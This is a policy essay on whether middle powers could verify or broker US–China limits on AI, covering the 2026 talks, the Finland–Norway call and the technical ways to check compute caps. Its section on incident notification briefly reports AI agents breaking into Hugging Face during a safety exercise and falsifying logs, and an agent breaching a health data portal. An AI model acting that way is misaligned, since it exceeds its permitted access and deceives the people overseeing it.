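# Middle Powers as Neutral Verifiers or Brokers of US–China Limits on AI

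## The proposal, and where US–China talks on AI stand

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence, and their governments have begun to talk about its dangers. These talks could one day lead both sides to accept limits on how they develop or use AI, such as a cap on the computing power used to train a single model or a requirement to test models before release. Each government would want to know that the other was complying, but each has reasons to keep the other's inspectors out of its laboratories and data centres. One answer is for a group of other countries to check compliance or help the two rivals agree on limits.

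By late November 2026 the United States and China had announced a dialogue, an alert channel and an understanding about military decisions, but no limit precise enough for an inspector to find either country in breach. The proposal is therefore a plan for verifying compliance with an agreement that does not exist yet, and any assessment of it must also consider whether the talks are heading towards one.

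The group might do four jobs. It might inspect compliance by sending people or instruments to data centres and deciding whether a party is keeping an agreement. It might evaluate models by running structured tests of what they can do and how they behave, whether or not any agreement obliges developers to pass them. It might host talks, offering a venue and carrying messages without suggesting an outcome, which diplomats call good offices. Or it might propose compromises that neither rival could put forward first without seeming weak. A state that inspects or evaluates acts as a verifier, and one that hosts or proposes acts as a broker. A host needs a discreet venue and the confidence of both sides, while an inspector needs engineers, a right of entry and a limit that can be measured.

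Middle powers are countries with real diplomatic, technical or economic weight that cannot match the United States or China in AI. Canada, for example, has its own AI developer, Cohere, but nothing on the scale of OpenAI. Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement, as inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) do when they check that a country has not diverted its uranium to weapons. Neutrality means taking no side in the rivalry. Switzerland, which belongs to no military alliance, is a familiar example. Impartiality means applying the same rules and methods to both sides, whatever one's alliances. Norway belongs to NATO and so can hardly call itself neutral between Washington and Beijing, but a Norwegian laboratory could run an identical test on an American and a Chinese model and report both results in the same way. Most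 of the likely candidates are in Norway's position, so the proposal depends largely on whether Beijing would accept verifiers that are impartial but not neutral.

Some writers instead want these countries to develop competitive AI models of their own. Uppsala University (2026) describes "AI bridge powers", mid-sized economies that would do this by pooling computing power, energy, talent and data, so that they wouldn't have to choose between depending on foreign systems and doing without them. *Blueprint for multinational AI development* (2025) makes a similar case. A bloc that took this advice would learn a great deal that an inspector needs to know, but it would also become a third competitor and find it harder to persuade the United States and China that it had no stake in the result.

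### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026 before December: in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The present form of the AI talks was set at the Washington summit. According to the White House fact sheet, as summarised in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the two governments would hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November. ("Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI in general.) They would also set up a communication channel for AI incidents, which some people likened to the Cold War "red telephone". Berkowitz noted that it was unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel, or what one side would have to tell the other.

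Beijing's account was more modest. According to the Chinese readout, reported in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries could continue their AI dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of the technology. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

More than six weeks later, the channel was apparently still only a plan. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, had pressed for it in the meetings before the summit. On 10 November he told an audience in New York that Washington and Beijing had agreed to set up a direct line for warning each other of serious incidents, roughly what the White House had announced in September. The one new element in the Reuters report of the speech, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times,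 2026), is that Bessent expected the two sides to "exchange best practices" for evaluating and testing advanced models before release. That would be useful, but it would not commit either government to testing anything.

Trump and Xi then met on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. Trump's public remarks there offered little that a negotiator could use. He called the technology "almost completely good", said it had "some bad elements" and added that "we have to watch it", as quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He has also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", which seems to cover most of what an international verifier might do.

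The one substantive result came out a day later, when Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. He described the agreement in two different ways, saying that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that neither country should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved (Reuters, carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The first version would cover a drone choosing its target, while the second might cover only the order to attack.

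VOA reported that no written statement from the talks contains the agreement. According to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, China's foreign ministry said that the two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control, but it mentioned no specific restrictions on military systems. The same article asks whether a commander's approval of a whole operation is enough or someone must confirm each strike, which any inspector would need to know first. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* says that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance.

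In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi set a precedent by agreeing that humans must control decisions to use nuclear weapons. If Bessent's account is right, that understanding has widened in two years to cover major military operations generally. So far, though, the only source for the military part is one American official.

Trump and Xi may meet for a fourth time at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, but as of 24 November they had not yet done so. Reuters listed two topics for the meeting, both about trade: the final shape of some tariff cuts and the future of a tariff truce.

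### The Finland–Norway call

While the two powers talked to each other, other governments began to ask for something more ambitious. On 21 September 2026 Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, and Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, launched an appeal about "frontier" models, meaning the most advanced ones. The official text, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), contains three requests:

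1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation by qualified people with enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents and make sure that countries in all regions have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
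3. Member states of the United Nations should start from the mechanisms they already have and consider founding an international body that could set standards, "enable verification" and call states together once AI capabilities cross certain thresholds.

The list on the Finnish president's website has 22 names from twenty countries and the European Commission, since Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The countries are Norway, Finland, Denmark, Iceland, Estonia, Latvia, Germany, the Netherlands, Ireland, Spain, Moldova, Türkiye, Kazakhstan, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Bahrain, the United Arab Emirates, Kenya and South Africa. Press counts vary a little. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, gave 21 countries a day later. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India are not on the list.

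The phrase "enable verification" in the third request is loose. It could mean sending inspectors, or only writing the standards that let others inspect. Press reports are more definite: Stanciuc writes that the new body would verify compliance, and cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* says it would carry out checks. The request is addressed to all UN members, including the United States and China. The text does not make the signatories the inspectors, or mention any agreement between Washington and Beijing for them to inspect.

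The founders' comments go further than the text. Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Stubb told Politico that he too would personally prefer a body of that kind within the UN, and that he wanted the United States and China to join because some safeguards would serve both their interests. He left the institutional form open to avoid putting off governments wary of the UN. InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026) reports that the organisers also chose not to ask for a slowdown or pause in AI development. That choice probably made the call easier to sign, and it means the call contains none of the limits on development that would need the most verification.

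António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, welcomed the initiative the same day, in a post that Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) reproduces. The call has 22 signatures, but it does not bind anyone, found an agency or specify the thresholds that would trigger action, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) pointed out. AlgorithmWatch, a civil-rights organisation in Berlin, objected to the whole approach. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, told the press that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on, and that the European Union and the American government could act at once by enforcing existing law and making developers liable. He has a point about speed, but his remedy depends on Washington's willingness to prosecute its own leading firms,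 and it would not reassure either power about the other.

On 9 November, French President Emmanuel Macron gathered about fifty participants for a meeting that ended in a second declaration, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Six governments signed: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain, five of which had already signed the Finland–Norway call. This time ten companies signed too, including OpenAI, Anthropic and the French developer Mistral. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* lists Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments among those that did not. The US Treasury secretary did take part in the meeting.

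The Paris commitments come closest to the second of the four jobs, evaluating models. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), developers promised to let qualified independent experts assess their systems and to build in ways to shut them down. The signatories would publish the non-sensitive results in a common public repository and study a dedicated mechanism for cooperating on serious incidents. BetaKit notes that it is unclear how this would be enforced. Still, evaluation has moved ahead of inspection because companies can invite testers in without a treaty.

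Britain signed neither declaration, but its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in September that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's upcoming G20 presidency, Stanciuc reported.

### Four possible limits, from easiest to hardest

A verifier's tasks would depend on what the United States and China agree to. The options below go from least to most demanding, based on the secrets each side would have to reveal and the freedom to build it would have to give up.

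**Incident notification.** Each government would promise to tell the other when an AI system caused, or nearly caused, serious harm across borders. In one recent incident, nearly 700 agents (AI programs that act on their own over many steps) built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise, and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that a likely trigger for notification would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. He said both governments would first need domestic rules requiring their big AI companies to report serious incidents to them. The two would then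 have to agree on a threshold for notification, and would probably need technical staff to run the system. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on incidents that do grave physical or economic damage, such as a cyberattack, launched by an AI system by accident, that forces a hospital to close.

Notification imposes little burden because it discloses an accident after the fact and leaves every laboratory free to continue its work. But an outsider could show that a government had failed to report an incident only by discovering it independently. A third party would therefore contribute more by helping to define the threshold for reporting than by policing it.

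**Testing before release.** The two powers would agree that no developer may release an advanced model until it has gone through specified tests. Bessent's planned exchange of testing practice is closely related and could supply the shared methods. A verifier would need access to the model, or at least to the tests and their results, which would involve commercial secrets and possibly military ones. The rule would also not cover what a company's systems do internally before release. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, happened during a safety exercise.

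**A cap on training compute.** Compute is the processing power used to train or run AI. Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations the computers perform. Suppose, for illustration, that the two sides set the cap at 10^27 FLOP. A hundred thousand chips, each sustaining 10^15 operations a second, would reach it in 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. A cap is attractive because inspectors can count chips and days. But the same chips could spend those 116 days answering users' questions, which the cap would allow. Inspectors must therefore learn something about the workload, meaning what the chips are being used for, which is the information a company or an army most wants to keep secret.

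The politics are a bigger obstacle than the arithmetic. Washington already restricts Chinese compute unilaterally through chip export licences. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, the Commerce Department moved to tighten access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. Bessent described American technological superiority as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. An equal cap set near the frontier would constrain the United States first, while a cap that preserved the present ratio would require China to accept second place. Getting both governments to accept either cap looks difficult.

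**Restrictions on AI research done by AI.** Laboratories increasingly use AI systems to write the code and run the experiments that go into the next generation of systems. Progress could then become too fast for humans to supervise, so a limit might require people to direct the work or forbid certain kinds of automated research. Such a limit would be hard to define, because even an AI that fixes a bug in training software is doing research of a sort. It would also be hard to verify, because fixing that bug and designing a new training method leave similar traces on a server. A verifier would need to see who, or what, made the decisions inside a developer's most secret projects, and both powers would be giving up what may be their quickest route to an advantage.

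The understanding that Bessent reported from Shenzhen, to keep humans involved in military decisions, falls outside this order. It restricts the use of AI but not its development. It is easy to endorse, but verifying it would require an outsider to inspect military command systems, which neither power is likely to allow.

### Why sceptics doubt that the dialogue will become arms control

Several people who follow the talks closely do not expect arms control in the usual sense, meaning agreed limits on what each side may build or deploy, with some way of checking them. Chris McGuire, who worked on the US National Security Council and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations, said that the limited results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship can bear. He argued that the United States does not want to give up its lead, while China is close enough to believe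 it can catch up and so does not want to freeze the gap. Other experts who spoke to VOA thought an incident mechanism was possible but comprehensive governance of AI was not.

The Shenzhen summit is an early but fair test of McGuire's remark, and the results mostly support him. The summit produced an understanding that one side described on television and the other did not spell out, and new chip restrictions came the same week. Bessent himself said on 10 November that the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences.

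The reply to the sceptics is that small agreements can lead to larger ones. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, expected no breakthrough in November but thought even a modest agreement could provide a foundation for later cooperation. McGuire himself granted that dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence. Bessent said the need for new areas of risk management would grow as the technology advanced. Another incident like the one at Hugging Face, this time across the Pacific, might change what both governments are willing to sign. But such shocks are hard to predict, and nothing the two governments have published commits them to a next step.

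If the sceptics are right, the four jobs have very different prospects. Inspectors would have nothing to inspect, and a state that offered to propose terms might find that neither side wanted them. Evaluators could keep working because they need companies' consent rather than a treaty. A host would be somewhat useful whenever direct talks failed, though Trump and Xi are currently meeting every few months without an intermediary.

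## What it takes to check a limit on AI

If the sceptics are wrong, Washington and Beijing might agree to cap training compute. Much of the research on verification deals with such a cap, because training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, which are easier to find and count than data or ideas.

Three long studies examine how to verify international agreements on AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, examines how the US and Chinese governments could check each other under a bilateral agreement. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the RAND think tank that had not yet been peer reviewed, sorts the possible checks into six largely independent layers. *Verification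 for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues), a University of Oxford report, rates several types of agreement by how well states could check them. All three assume that the inspected party is a capable state that will cheat if it thinks it can get away with it.

Baker and colleagues divide verification into two tasks, confirming that each side's declaration is true and confirming that it leaves nothing out. A government that wanted to cheat would look for the weakest check, so careful inspection of declared sites achieves little if nobody searches for undeclared ones.

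### Declaring and counting the chips

Each government starts by listing the data centres that hold AI chips, with the number and type of chips in each and their owners. It updates the list whenever chips move or change owners. Scher and Thiergart thought that governments could set up such a register within a year. The register would use the definition of an AI chip from American export controls, which leave out most gaming and general-purpose processors.

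Chips already in use would be difficult to register. Manufacturers had shipped millions of them by 2024, and Scher and Thiergart knew of no central record of where they went. A truthful Chinese list might include chips that reached China in breach of American export rules. Beijing would be unlikely to want to give that list to American officials, but it might be more willing to give it to a third party. The register would also have to cover other countries, since Chinese companies rent chips in data centres abroad. Baker and colleagues say an agreement would need commitments from every state that hosts computing on this scale, so some of the countries that might supply inspectors would also have to admit them.

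Inspectors then visit the declared sites and check that a random sample of the listed chips is present. The sample can be small. If an operator has secretly moved 5,000 of its 100,000 listed chips elsewhere, an inspector who checks 60 entries at random has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95^60) of finding at least one missing chip. The inspector must read each chip's unique identifier, or the operator could fill the gaps with other hardware. Between visits, cameras and controls at the gates make it harder to move chips unseen. The START nuclear arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union provided for similar continuous monitoring.

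Counting requires inspectors to enter the building, but they need no new technology and don't have to see any code. A team from Finland or Singapore could do it as well as an American or Chinese one.

Chips could also be located remotely, which would spare the host some visits. Servers at known places send the chip a message and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds cannot be more than 1,500 kilometres from the server, and replies to several servers narrow the area further. This gives only an approximate location, which may suit a host that would rather not reveal an exact address. Each chip signs its replies with a secret key so that another device cannot answer in its place, but anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location.

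Scher and Thiergart doubted that existing chips could protect a cryptographic key from a determined state, and in late 2024 they estimated that secure new chips were at least two years away. A sealed box around existing chips, with a small security processor inside, might take one to two years to develop and another year to manufacture and install. A third party could run the servers. But both powers would still have to trust the hardware, and neither has much reason to trust a security feature designed by the other's chip companies, such as Nvidia or Huawei.

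### Finding out what the chips are doing

A count measures only how much training a site could do, so the operator would also keep a log of every job, and the verifier would test the log.

The least intrusive test that Scher and Thiergart describe checks the cables between chips. When many chips train one model, they constantly exchange gradients, the corrections each chip calculates for the model's internal numbers, and this takes very fast connections. A chip answering a user's question only has to pass text in and out. Inspectors could therefore require the operator to divide its chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and slow links between groups. The groups could still serve users but could not efficiently join in one large training run. Inspectors would check the cabling and leave cameras behind, without seeing any code. However, links slow enough to prevent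 training might also be too slow for images or video, and researchers might find ways of training that need less communication.

Inspectors could also use power meters, because training and serving users load the chips in different patterns. A state could disguise the pattern, for example by accepting a 20% slowdown in training to make it look like serving. To counter this, the two researchers Scher and Thiergart propose letting inspectors see the code once, while it runs, and record its power draw, then compare later readings with that record. Scher and Thiergart think this could plausibly work even against a competent cheat.

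Baker and colleagues, however, count this kind of classification as only a supplementary method, because it is too coarse to separate one type of training from another. The disagreement matters less for a flat cap, since inspectors would mainly need to tell training from everything else. If the cap exempted medical models, say, the objection would be hard to overcome.

Finer checks need more access. Devices on the network cables could sample the data passing between chips and compare it with the log, or verifiers could re-run samples of the declared training on computers that both sides trust. They could also use confidential computing, a security feature on some AI chips that lets two parties run an agreed program on secret data without seeing each other's data. Baker and colleagues doubt that today's versions would withstand an attack by a state. They cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities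 disclosed in 2024 in this family of security technologies from Intel and AMD. Hardware flaws are also expensive to fix. Replacing four million AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. They think engineers might build and install monitoring devices outside the chips after perhaps several months of focused work, though they leave open what this would cost at scale. Baker and colleagues expect that a state could circumvent both these devices and the features built into chips until researchers make substantial progress.

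Some of that work has begun. On 28 July 2026, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the American government to support tools for pacing automated AI development, according to Amodo's post *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm that builds such tools, is creating a pilot system for re-running work on a single rack of Nvidia chips. Lucid Computing, a start-up, has fitted monitoring equipment to racks in a research cluster, where a government-funded team tries to defeat it and publishes the results, including the failures. Both companies stand to gain if the problem can be solved, and both are working with racks, which are far smaller than a data centre with 100,000 chips.

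This would be harder for an outside verifier than counting, because the verifier would need engineers who understood the hardware about as well as the developers did. It might provide a site instead. Scher and Thiergart suggest that the trusted computers might need a new building in a neutral country, and Harack and colleagues also rely on a neutral data centre, which the parties would build and guard together.

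### Looking for chips that nobody declared

Satellite images, which anyone can buy, can show large construction sites, cooling equipment and power lines. But Scher and Thiergart warn that they are unlikely to show whether a data centre is used for AI, and more than 80% of data-centre electricity goes to other work. A site with 5,000 H100s (a common Nvidia AI chip) draws about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. Around 500 data centres worldwide already have more than 10 megawatts of capacity, so a site of that size would not stand out. Scher and Thiergart think that searching for buildings might work if only sites with more than 50,000 chips mattered. A state could disguise a smaller site as another kind of facility or put it underground.

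For that reason they would rather track chips than buildings. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips, and those factories depend on a few suppliers. A verifier with access to the makers' records could trace each chip from the factory to the data centre and check sales against the declared totals. The Netherlands, a likely member of a middle-power group, has particular leverage because it is home to ASML, the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. But chips that Huawei designs and Chinese factories produce don't appear in foreign sales records, so the verifier would also need to enter factories in China.

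Intelligence agencies can look for hidden sites without the host's consent by recruiting sources, intercepting messages or breaking into computers. The US and China will do this whatever they sign. A third party is in a weaker position. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies, and that states would run new risks if they authorised an international body to spy. A middle-power verifier would therefore depend on tips, often from one rival about the other, and would have to decide whether to demand an inspection based on evidence it could not fully examine.

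### Staff who might talk

A large secret project needs many people, and some of them may reveal it. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in the models' technical papers and found 287 for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini. Those lists probably leave out the people who built and maintained the data centres. Verifiers could interview all these workers and offer them rewards and a confidential channel for reports. Regular meetings in person would make it harder for an employer to silence anyone.

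These methods need little new technology, and they strengthen the others. A state that tampered with a chip's security features, for example, would have to involve designers, factory staff or technicians, any of whom might report it. But the reliability of these methods is hard to estimate. A government could involve only a small, loyal and closely watched team in a violation, and an engineer who told foreigners about a secret state project would risk prosecution in either country. Some insiders might find it easier to approach a Norwegian or Singaporean official than one from the rival power, which is a modest argument for a third party.

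The table puts the checks side by side. The last column is an inference from the access and skills that each one requires.

| Check | Access it needs | Is it ready? | Could a third party do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of sites and chips | Owners' records | Within about a year | Yes, if both sides trust it with the list |
| Counting chips on site | Entry, chip identifiers, cameras | Yes | Yes |
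| Location reports from chips | Secure new chips, or sealed boxes around old ones | No; two years or more of work | Partly; it could run the servers |
| Slow links between groups of chips | Cabling and cameras | Close; minor changes to existing technology | Yes, with network engineers |
| Power and network sensors | Devices in the data centre, sometimes code | Pilots | Only with specialist engineers |
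| Satellite images | None on site | Yes, for large sites | Yes |
| Chip sales and factory records | Makers' books and entry to factories | In part; old chips are a gap | Yes, with help from the makers' governments |
| Intelligence | No consent | Yes | Hardly; it would rely on tips |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Private contact with staff | Yes, but reliability is uncertain | Yes |

### How small a hidden site matters

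A worked example, with illustrative numbers, gives a sense of scale. Set the cap at 10^26 FLOP, a tenth of the figure in the earlier example. Each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second but averages 40% of that, because chips spend time waiting for data. A site with 100,000 chips then delivers

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second,

and it reaches the cap in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. A hidden site with 5,000 such chips delivers a twentieth as much and needs about 580 days. In general, the number of days is roughly 2.9 million divided by the number of chips.

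Monthly visits to the big declared site would be too infrequent, because a whole training run could start and finish between them. Inspectors would need permanent cameras and meters there. They would also have to keep a running total of the computing used, since an operator can save a half-trained model and resume training later.

Inspectors have more time to find hidden sites. If yearly searches were certain to find any site, a single site with fewer than about 7,900 chips could not reach the cap between searches. Scher and Thiergart want verification to make a forbidden run take more than 100 times as long as it otherwise would. Compared with the 100,000-chip site, that means inspectors would have to find any hidden stock of more than about 1,000 chips. A stock of that size would take about eight years to reach the cap.

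A cheat could improve on these figures by copying a legal model that had already reached the cap and continuing to train it at the hidden site. This would skip the 580 days the site would otherwise need to reach a size that its owner could have trained openly. Any further training would violate the limit, but 5,000 chips would add only about 5% of the cap each month. To prevent this, a verifier would have to watch the data leaving declared sites as well as the chips.

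Pooling chips across hidden sites is a bigger problem, since twenty sites with 5,000 chips each have as many chips as the big declared one. Scher and Thiergart expect training across scattered sites to become practical, with a penalty that a state would accept. If the penalty were 30% more time, the twenty sites would finish in about 38 days, and none would use more than 6 megawatts. Newer chips would make the sites even harder to spot, because performance per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. After two years, a 6-megawatt site could do the same work with about 2.3 megawatts.

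Chip records are good at catching large projects that satellites would miss because the chips are spread across many small sites. Nvidia was on course to ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024, according to an estimate that Baker and colleagues cite. A hoard of 100,000 would be 5 to 7% of that year's supply, a gap that even a fairly rough ledger should reveal, while a single site with 5,000 chips would be at most a third of one per cent.

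Better training methods weaken the cap even when the count is perfect. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls about threefold each year. A model that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take a ninth of that in two years, and the 5,000-chip site could train it in about 64 days without breaking the cap. The two powers could lower the cap at the same rate, but inspectors would then have to find sites of about 560 chips instead of 5,000. Baker and colleagues conclude that no agreement is likely to hold back a given capability indefinitely. They see verification as a way to monitor the newest systems while governments prepare defences.

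### Secrecy and the difficulty of proving a negative

A check that gives the inspector more confidence usually exposes more of the host's secrets. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency–security trade-off, following work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman on why arms control is rare. Its severity depends on how sensitive the information is and how much the inspector sees beyond what the agreement covers. It also depends on what the rival has learned by spying, since a state loses nothing by revealing what its rival already knows. Saddam Hussein obstructed UN weapons inspectors partly because he feared they would disclose details of his security apparatus that foreign powers could use against him.

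Under a compute cap, a host reveals the least when inspectors only count chips, but even a count shows where the chips are. An army that depended on AI would not want its rival to know those locations. Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, despite the same risk. Code is more sensitive. Scher and Thiergart say that, in some futures where states need verification, a model's code and internal numbers would be among a government's most closely guarded secrets, on a par with the location of its nuclear weapons.

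Engineers can narrow the trade-off between inspection and secrecy with information barriers, which show an inspector only a yes-or-no result. Governments can also keep AI data centres away from military bases, so that inspecting a data centre does not expose a base. Harack and colleagues raise the possibility of building data centres in containers, which inspectors would examine closely before the owner moved them to an undisclosed place. Exempting military sites would make a cap easier to sign, but it would give a country that wanted to cheat an obvious place to do so.

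Even full access to every declared site cannot rule out a violation at an undeclared one. A state can prove that it has a powerful model by demonstrating it, but it has no equivalent way to prove that it has not trained one. According to Harack and colleagues, verifiers start from declarations, look for omissions by independent means, and account for as many chips as they can. The supply of chips is finite, so the more computing power verifiers account for, the less remains for a violation.

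The last of these requires subtracting the computing time verifiers can account for from the total a site has available. A chip-hour is one chip working for one hour. With the figures above, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours, and a site with 100,000 chips has 72 million available in 30 days. If verifiers can account for 90% of them, the remaining 7.2 million are far too few for a forbidden run. But over ten months, the unexplained chip-hours would be enough for one. A 10% margin of error at this site gives a cheat as much computing time as a hidden site with 10,000 chips.

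Verifiers can therefore make a large violation slow, expensive and likely to be discovered, but they cannot certify that none has happened. George Shultz, the US secretary of state, told Congress in 1988 that "there is no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification," though he thought the checks in the nuclear missile treaty he was discussing were good enough. How good checks must be depends on how much one undetected violation would matter. The great powers accepted a ban on biological weapons with no verification protocol, partly because they doubted that secret cheating would seriously threaten them. The United States and China would probably worry more about secret cheating on AI limits.

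### Limits that chip counting does not reach

A better training method can raise a model's abilities just as more chips can, but it leaves almost nothing to inspect because it may be only a few pages of code or an idea in a researcher's head. Governments could restrict the large experiments that researchers use to test such ideas, which Baker and colleagues mention as a way to gain time, though one with serious drawbacks. Harack and colleagues say that controlling the ideas themselves would require controls on people, which they consider very hard to enforce.

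A cap on training does not limit heavy use of existing models. Developers increasingly get better answers by giving a model more computing time on each question, so a state could add capability with chips that were within the rules. To limit this, a verifier would have to know about every running copy of a model. Scher and Thiergart think the most promising approach is to keep the model's weights (the internal numbers that training produces) in a few guarded data centres and monitor those closely. Security strong enough for that could take many years to develop. It would not contain models whose weights have already been published, as several Chinese companies do with theirs, and small models can run on a laptop.

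AI systems that carry out AI research combine both problems. A power meter may give much the same reading for an AI agent working on a new training method as for one answering customers, because in both cases the chips are running an existing model. If the research succeeds, the next model will need less computing, and the cap will constrain less. With AI doing the research, fewer people will know what the laboratory is doing, which weakens the checks that rely on staff.

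Inspectors inside the laboratories could observe more of this work than any sensor could detect. Amodo proposes a narrower technical check to prove that the model doing a company's internal research has passed agreed tests. Inspectors would then know which model was doing the research, but would still have to find out what it had discovered.

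## The case for a middle-power verifier, and the IAEA as its model

Since a middle power's team could count chips as well as an American or Chinese one, the choice of inspector is mostly political.

Some kind of inspector is needed because, as Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, restraint is rational only if each side has enough confidence that the other is restrained too. Wagman, a Harvard fellow, used to chair the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering. She notes that independent evaluators inside American companies, which Anthropic's chief executive has proposed, would not tell either government whether the other was complying. She wants cheating to be easy enough to detect, and its consequences serious enough, that both governments prefer to comply.

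### Why an outsider

If American inspectors accused China of hiding a data centre, Beijing could call the charge a pretext for new chip restrictions, and other governments would struggle to tell who was right. A Norwegian or Singaporean inspector would have less to gain from a false accusation. The IAEA played a similar role in March 2003, when its director, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the UN Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. American officials had claimed the opposite. The United States invaded that month and found no such programme. The IAEA's finding gave doubtful governments a reason to stay out of the war, but it could not stop the United States, which had already decided to invade.

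Supporters also say that countries exposed to the risks of AI deserve a say in controlling them. Accascina, a former UN development official, points out in *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side* (2026) that British and American government institutes already test new models under voluntary agreements with developers, and asks why the other 191 UN members should go without that assurance. As an example of the present arrangement, Accascina says the White House used export controls to take Anthropic's most capable model offline for everyone, then let about a hundred American institutions use it two weeks later. *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), published in the Indian newspaper The Tribune, makes the same complaint about the US–China dialogue, arguing that it verifies nothing and should become part of a system that other countries can see and audit.

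Having a stake in the result is a good argument for giving middle powers a seat on the body that supervises the inspectors. It is a weaker argument for having them do the inspecting, since referees are not usually chosen for having a stake in the result. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, posted on the forum LessWrong, shows where the argument can lead. It proposes a coalition of middle powers that would deter any country, including the superpowers, from building AI far more capable than humans. Whatever the proposal's merits, neither Washington nor Beijing would be likely to choose such a coalition to judge a dispute between them.

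A more practical argument is that a limit would also have to cover other countries that host large numbers of AI chips. Those countries might resent admitting American or Chinese inspectors to enforce rules they had no part in writing. They would find a common inspectorate with staff from many countries easier to accept.

The last argument is that an outside verifier could protect each side's secrets. If each power gave the verifier a full list of its data centres, the verifier could inspect both sets and tell each government only whether the other was within the cap, so neither would learn where its rival kept its chips. Tran (2026) argues more broadly in *Brokerage in the Black Box* that when great powers cannot credibly verify each other's AI capabilities or commitments, states with technical skill and ties to both sides, such as South Korea, Singapore and India, gain influence by certifying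 and mediating. She compares AI with medicines, which regulators approve on trial evidence without knowing exactly how each drug works. An outsider could likewise certify that a developer had followed agreed procedures without understanding everything inside the model.

But one of the strategies Tran describes is "delay and hedging", in which a state avoids commitments to keep its access to both camps. That may be sensible foreign policy for Singapore, but an inspector must sometimes announce that one side has cheated. A government that values good relations with both powers has a strong reason to find the evidence inconclusive.

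### A bloc of inspectors or an international agency

Middle powers could organise verification in two ways. In one, a group such as Norway, Canada and Singapore would sign an agreement with the United States and China, hire inspectors and publish findings in its own name. In the other, the same countries would fund and staff an international body, and its inspectors would answer to that body instead of their home governments.

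A bloc of middle powers could start sooner than an international agency because only a handful of governments would need to agree. It would also be easier to pressure. If Canada put its name to a finding against the United States, Washington could threaten Canadian exports, and Beijing could do the same to Australia over a finding against China. An international agency would share responsibility for its findings among more countries, but it would probably give the two powers seats on its board. Euratom, a regional inspectorate, checks civilian nuclear material inside the European Union, but it inspects its own members, and a bloc that inspected two much stronger outsiders would be new.

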